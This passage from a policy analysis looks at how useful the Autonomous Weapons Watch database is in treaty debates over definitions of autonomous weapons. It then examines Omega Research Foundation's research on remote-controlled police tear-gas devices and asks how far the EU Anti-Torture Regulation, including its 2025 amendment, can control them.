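The most obvious use of the database is to answer people who call autonomous weapons hypothetical. In its guide, FLI says that such weapons already exist and refers readers to Autonomous Weapons Watch for an overview. A page of named products and manufacturers is more persuasive to a diplomat new to the subject than a general warning about the future.

The governments that resist a treaty no longer rely on the claim that autonomous weapons are imaginary. Russia said in September that it already saw great advantages in these weapons, and the United States proposed that states share their experience of applying the law to them. Both positions assume that the weapons are real. Adding more products to the database would not rebut Russia's argument about who should define human control or Singapore's about a treaty without the major powers.

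Real weapons are useful for testing a proposed rule. Spear 3 is an autonomous weapon under a definition based on capability, because its radar seeker can reportedly recognise targets by itself. It does not yet meet a definition based on actual use, because MBDA is still developing it. Once it is in service, whether it meets that second definition could change from one mission to the next, depending on whether the pilot or the seeker picks out the target.

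The Seagull, an uncrewed boat made by the Israeli company Elbit, could steer itself while a person on shore aims and fires, so the lack of a crew does not make it an autonomous weapon. A definition based on capability would include the Seagull only if its software could also select and attack a target. A definition based on use would require evidence that a navy had let the software do so. Under that definition, if an operator always made the decision to fire, the boat would count as a remote-controlled weapon whatever its software could do.

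Each definition has drawbacks for a treaty. Governments can apply a definition based on capability before a weapon reaches the battlefield, as they would have to do to ban its development. But that definition would also cover weapons that armies only ever use under close control, and a software update could change a weapon's category. A definition based on use addresses the conduct that causes harm, but it applies too late to stop production, and outsiders can seldom verify how a weapon was used.

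The ICRC's draft clause would prohibit weapons "designed or used" so that the presence of a person triggers them. If Spear 3 searches only for tanks and air defences, the ban would not cover it, and the rules on human control would apply instead. A weapon can therefore belong in the database and still be lawful under the treaty the ICRC wants.

### Has the database influenced anyone?

The clearest documented use of the database is by FLI itself. All six pictures on the cover of its August 2024 guide for diplomats come from Autonomous Weapons Watch:

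| Weapon | Maker | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Altius 600 | Anduril | United States |
| UTAP-22 Mako | Kratos | United States |
| Lanius | Elbit | Israel |
| Seagull | Elbit | Israel |
| Arion-SMET | Hanwha | South Korea |
| Sharp Claw | Norinco | China |

Five of the six come from countries that the same FLI guide lists as opposing a treaty. For a negotiator, this suggests which governments have an industry to protect.

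FLI also cites the database and a *Politico* article in a footnote for the statement that Israel is "actively developing, testing, producing, and using" autonomous weapons. A product catalogue can support the claims about development and production, but it is weak evidence of use.

None of this shows that the database influenced governments, and the timing suggests that any effect has been small. Latin American and Caribbean states, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president all called for a treaty in 2023, before the database launched in March 2024. By August 2024, FLI counted 119 states in favour, 10 against and 59 undeclared. According to the United Nations transcript, six of the ten opponents (India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) spoke at the September 2026 session. All six welcomed the experts' report, but none called for negotiations on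 a binding treaty. The database may still have helped individual diplomats prepare, which public statements would be unlikely to show, but there is no basis for crediting it with changing any state's position.

### Does the list prejudge the definition?

FLI described the weapons in the database as the "most concerning" autonomous weapons, and its campaign page lists the database among several resources "to support the push for regulation". A sceptical government could object that FLI decided what counts as an autonomous weapon, listed examples, and then offered the list as proof that such weapons need a treaty. India's complaint about stigma could also apply, since listing a product among the "most concerning" weapons in effect accuses the company that makes it.

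FLI's wording elsewhere gives the objection some support. Its narrower definition covers only weapons that kill people and does not fit every entry. FLI also dates the "first documented use" of an autonomous weapon on its campaign page to March 2021, the month of the disputed UN report on Libya.

Readers can check an entry against its public sources. This works well for a weapon's maker or range, but less well for its autonomy, because the source is often the manufacturer. Even checking every entry would not show which weapons FLI left out, or why.

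The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the database to define autonomous weapons or count how many a country has, but it gives little reason to dismiss the database's records on a particular missile or drone. FLI could address much of the objection by marking whether each entry fits the description of autonomous weapons that governments, including Russia and the United States, agreed on in September 2026.

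## What has Omega found about remote-controlled police weapons, and can torture-trade law control them?

Police forces and prisons also buy machines that let an operator use force from a distance, but the talks in Geneva concern weapons of war. Omega's main study of these machines, *Tear Gassing by Remote Control* (Crowley, 2015), surveyed ceiling-mounted dispensers, automatic launchers, ground robots and drones that release riot control agents. These agents are chemical irritants, such as tear gas, whose effects should pass soon after exposure ends. Michael Crowley was a research associate at Omega and coordinated a research project on non-lethal weapons at Bradford University, and the two organisations produced the report jointly. Some of the evidence came from brochures in Omega's archive. Omega's Robin Ballantyne took the cover photograph, of an Israeli riot-control drone called Cyclone,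 at Milipol a month before publication.

Crowley warned that commercial secrecy had limited the research, so the survey could not represent the whole market. Nobody had yet documented widespread police use, although press reports described interest from forces in China, India, Turkey and elsewhere. According to EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, police drones can now carry add-ons such as thermal cameras "and even tear gas".

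### A robot with 450 pepper balls

RiotBot, a ground robot from the Spanish company Technorobot, carries a carbine loaded with 450 balls of PAVA, a synthetic pepper irritant. The carbine fires 900 balls a minute, so it could fire the full load in about 30 seconds. One operator can drive the robot, aim the gun and fire from more than 1.5 kilometres away, using video from the robot's cameras.

In its earlier marketing, Technorobot listed "urban warfare" among the situations it had studied for the robot. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits riot control agents as a method of warfare but lets police use them in suitable "types and quantities". Spain's government told the researchers that the robot seemed to have a lawful purpose and any export would need a licence.

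The American company Inspectorbot advertised Mega Hurtz, a robot with a modified paintball gun, for uses including crowd control and "intimidation", but it told the researchers that no police force or army had bought one.

The evidence is firmer for TG Guard, a system of tear gas dispensers for prison ceilings. An officer at a locked console chooses which dispensers to fire and, in a typical installation, whether to release a low, medium or high concentration. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* reported in 1990 that the jail in Camden, New Jersey, had installed a system to tear-gas prisoners, and Crowley cites its coverage as evidence that some American prisons had TG Guard. The manufacturer was still promoting the system in 2015 and said it was in use around the world. Crowley could find no details, so there is evidence that a system was installed in Camden but no record of any particular release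 of gas.

### Dose, distance and automatic release

Tear gas is more dangerous when people cannot get away from it. In a locked prison dining hall, it can build up until it causes serious injury or death, and prisoners may crush one another trying to leave. Outdoors, a launcher that fires many rounds over a wide area exposes bystanders as well as the intended targets. Sphinx, a French launcher, can fire three 1.5-kilogram tear gas munitions at once and covers about 3,000 square metres.

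Outsiders can rarely check these risks in advance. *New Frontiers*, by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and Physicians for Human Rights, is part of a report on which Omega was a partner. It notes that when companies develop weapons in secret, the dangers may only become clear once police use them on civilians.

An operator watching a screen may also find it harder to tell a violent protester from someone running away. DroneLife (2016), a trade news site, wrote that bystanders' videos have often helped to expose police violence, but that filming "an anonymous quadcopter" does not identify the officer flying it. The drone's camera and flight log could identify the officer if the police keep and release the records.

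Crowley also feared that work on remote-controlled weapons would make autonomous ones easier to build. RiotBot already has cameras and a motorised gun turret, so automatic targeting might need little new hardware.

Some devices in the survey already worked without an operator's decision. The German company SIDAG developed a system that detected an intruder, gave a warning and then released tear gas "in automatic doses" if the person kept going. A Chinese state-owned factory sold tear gas mines that went off when somebody lifted them or knocked them over. The victim's movement triggers both weapons. Neither needs AI, and both are much simpler than a robot that tries to recognise a threat.

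Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) examines what autonomous weapons would mean for policing. Under human rights law, police may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine could not judge whether a protest had turned violent or persuade someone to surrender. People might not know how to behave in front of a robot, and it could mistake their fear for a threat. They might also stay away from lawful protests if they expected to face such weapons.

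This argument relies partly on Human Rights Watch's forecast that software is unlikely ever to interpret people as well as a human officer does, which is risky given the rapid progress in AI. The arguments about frightened bystanders and deterred protesters are stronger because they would still apply if the machine were very accurate. The last-resort rule matters less for tear gas than for bullets, but a tear gas robot would still have to meet the tests of necessity and proportionality.

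### The case for keeping officers at a distance

Police and manufacturers defend these weapons as a way to protect officers. Major Maher Bin Haider of the Dubai police, who designed an armed riot-control vehicle, said in 2013 that officers sometimes got hurt approaching a riot and that a remote-controlled machine would reduce injuries. The makers of TG Guard say it spares prison officers from entering a room where inmates could injure them or take them hostage.

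A less lethal weapon may also give police an alternative to gunfire. Crowley accepts this for hand-held sprays and grenades, provided police have tested them properly and follow human rights standards. He also accepts that some remote-controlled devices could be useful in policing. An operator who is in no danger might wait longer before using any force.

But an operator who is a kilometre away cannot claim self-defence, so needs some other lawful reason to fire. Remote control might also make force more frequent, because it makes force easier for the police to use. To settle the question, researchers would need records of injuries and shootings from police forces with and without these machines, but in 2015 police made little use of them.

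Some machines combine both kinds of force. MAARS, an American military robot, carries a machine gun and a launcher that can fire tear gas grenades. An operator might use tear gas instead of bullets, or use it to drive people into the open where they can be shot. Crowley calls the second use a "force multiplier".

### How the EU Anti-Torture Regulation works

The EU Anti-Torture Regulation controls trade in goods that people could use for torture, ill-treatment or execution. The EU adopted it in 2005, and it took effect on 30 July 2006, according to Omega Research Foundation's *Review of EU Anti-Torture Regulation and its implementation*. Regulation 2019/125 replaced it in 2019 as a codification, which gathers earlier amendments into one document. Omega dates the strengthening of the main rules to 2016, while Amnesty International (2025) dates a substantial strengthening of the law to 2019.

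The European Commission's *Activities and consultations of the Anti-Torture Coordination Group* (2025) describes how the law divides goods into lists with different rules. Annex II covers goods whose only practical use is execution, torture or other ill-treatment, such as spiked batons and electric shock belts. Nobody may import these goods into the EU, export them from it or send them through it. The law also bans technical assistance for them, including training, and forbids companies to advertise them or display them at trade fairs.

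Annex III covers goods that have a lawful use but carry a risk of abuse, such as stun guns and pepper spray. Exporters, brokers and providers of technical assistance for these goods need a licence from a national authority for each case. Brokering includes arranging a sale between two countries outside the EU. The authority must refuse a licence if it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that somebody might use the goods for torture or other ill-treatment. A separate list covers drugs for lethal injections but still allows trade in them for medical use.

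The display ban suits Omega's work at trade fairs, because a photograph of a banned product on a stand in the EU is evidence of an offence.

Article 24 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/125 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) lets the Commission amend the lists by a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new regulation. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the governments in the Council can object. The Commission reviews the whole law every five years.

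### The 2025 amendment

The latest amendment took effect on 20 August 2025, according to *NTE 2025/24* (2025), a British government notice for Northern Ireland, where the law still applies. The European Commission's *Anti-torture measures* lists nine new categories of banned goods and six of licensed goods.

Two of the new bans cover devices of the kind Crowley had described ten years earlier. One covers indoor wall or ceiling units that release irritants by remote control, a description that closely fits TG Guard. The other covers equipment and explosive projectiles for spreading "injurious quantities" of riot control agents from the air. Goods that now need a licence include rubber and plastic bullets and multi-barrel launchers, which may be mounted on a ground robot. The full lists are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation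 (EU) 2019/125* (2025).

Omega sits on the Commission's expert group, which assessed new products during 2023 and considered moving some goods from the licensed list to the banned one, according to the European Commission (2024). Omega also belongs to the United Against Torture Consortium (2025), which responded to the public consultation on the draft. The Commission received only six responses, two of them from non-governmental organisations, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 21.5.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2025).

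Omega therefore had unusually good access, but the Commission also relied on its own 2020 review and on reports by the UN Special Rapporteur on Torture, an independent expert. These documents don't show whether the new bans would have existed without Omega.

Omega and its partners want the EU to go further. In Omega Research Foundation's *European Union Significantly Strengthens Region-Wide Efforts to End the Torture Trade* (2025), they call for bans on multi-barrel launchers, ammunition containing several projectiles and direct-contact shock weapons. They also want export licences for handcuffs and police batons. All of these are physical products, and the groups make no demands about targeting software in the statement.

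### A robot and a program under the lists

If Technorobot exported its RiotBot, a remote-controlled tear gas weapon, to a police force outside the EU today, neither of the new bans would apply, because the robot is not part of a building and does not fly. It would probably need a licence, since the entry for launchers covers remote-controlled weapons on unmanned ground vehicles that fire chemical irritants. PAVA has its own entry on the licensed list. The Spanish authorities would then have to consider who was buying the robot and how that force was likely to use it.

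The answer could change if the same gun were on a drone. The ban would then cover the gun if it could deliver an injurious amount of irritant or was "inherently inaccurate". The law would still not control the drone itself, because the entry does not cover "aerial platforms as such". The entry gives no figure for an injurious dose, so two countries could decide differently about the same device.

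Another company could sell a program that finds people in RiotBot's video and aims the turret at them. Each entry in the two lists pairs a customs code with a description of a physical product or chemical, and none covers software. The licensing authority could take the program into account if it came installed in the robot, but if the buyer downloaded it later, exporting it would need no licence under either list.

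The law's rule against hiding listed components inside unlisted products would not cover the program, because the program is not a listed component. Engineers who installed the program on a listed launcher might need a licence for technical assistance. Some programs could also fall under the EU's separate controls on military goods or dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

The ban on indoor dispensers may not cover automatic devices, because it applies to equipment that somebody activates "using a remote-control system". SIDAG's system released gas when it detected an intruder, so on a literal reading it would not be banned. One entry for licensed dispensers also excludes indoor wall and ceiling units, although a broader entry for "launchers and dissemination devices" might apply. An automatic dispenser could then face a milder rule than one that an officer controls.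 The drafters probably did not intend this, since they thought it necessary to exempt burglar alarms that release harmless fog. The Commission could close the gap by changing a few words.

### How far the model extends

Omega has not proposed using the Anti-Torture Regulation to control autonomous weapons. The case for using it as a model is an inference from how the regulation works. In 2015, Crowley made recommendations mainly to the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, and also asked governments to assess new police weapons before using them. Human Rights Watch wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons that would apply to policing as well as war.

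Its basic structure does carry over. Crowley wanted to prohibit devices that are inherently unsuitable for policing and strictly regulate the rest, which is how the EU lists work. A robot that gave an operator no way to approve its firing at people might belong on the banned list, while one that always needed approval could require a licence.

However, many weapons have both modes, and an authority that licensed a robot for manual use only could do little to check its settings abroad. The EU's test for drone-mounted dispensers is easier to apply because an inspector can measure how much irritant a container holds.

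Updating the lists is also slower than the Commission's phrase "living instrument" suggests. The Commission presented a draft of the latest changes to national experts in November 2023 and adopted the final version 18 months later. A software company can change a product in days, so the entries would need to describe what a program does, such as selecting people as targets, rather than name products.

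Annex III also excludes firearms, dual-use items and goods under the EU's arms export rules, so a military robot like MAARS would probably go through a different licensing system. Those other systems require licences too, but a weapon's classification could decide which human rights test applies.

It is also hard to judge how well the existing licences work. In December 2025 the Commission concluded that member states were implementing the law satisfactorily. But the law requires public implementation reports every year, and Chandler (2025), in *Uncovering the Limits of Transparency*, a blog post from an internship at Omega, found none for many of the countries she checked. The Commission's annual report covers the licences that member states grant and refuse, but without the national reports outsiders have a harder time examining how a particular country handles risky sales.

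### Producers outside the EU and the work at the UN

Many of the machines in Crowley's survey came from companies in the United States, Israel and China. The EU can stop these companies from sending banned goods through its territory or displaying them in Paris, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from selling directly to a police force in Africa. A law on foreign trade also does not prevent a European police force from using equipment made in its own country.

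Other countries can copy the lists. The Government of Albania (2025) has drafted a decision that reproduces them almost word for word, including the bans on drone-mounted and indoor dispensers. Unlike China and the United States, Albania wants to join the EU and so has a reason to align its laws with the EU's. The Omega Research Foundation's *Regional Briefing on the Trade in Law Enforcement Equipment Used for Torture* (2026) covers Albania and the other candidate countries and makes recommendations on their trade controls.

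A worldwide agreement would reach more producers. In September 2017 the EU, Argentina and Mongolia launched the Alliance for Torture-Free Trade, whose members promise to restrict exports of torture and execution equipment. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in June 2019, and the Secretary-General then reported that common international standards could make regulation more effective. A group of governmental experts, separate from the one on autonomous weapons, reported in 2022. The group agreed that parts of the EU lists could serve as a starting point but wanted to draw on other models too.

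In 2023 the Special Rapporteur, Alice Edwards, went further by listing 20 types of equipment that states should prohibit, proposing controls on others and recommending an international agreement. Omega and other members of the Torture-Free Trade Network campaign for a treaty, and in July 2025 Omega was still asking the EU to press for a UN process to establish one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another route, and it already binds most of the world. In 2015, Crowley asked its members to decide which ways of delivering tear gas the treaty prohibits. Crowley (2018) wrote in *Stop Turning a Blind Eye to Tear Gas Misuse* that no member had publicly raised a case of police misuse within the treaty's organisation, and that the organisation's governing bodies had not addressed what counts as "law enforcement". Even with clear answers, the treaty would cover only chemicals, so a robot that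 fired rubber bullets or electric-shock darts would need separate rules.
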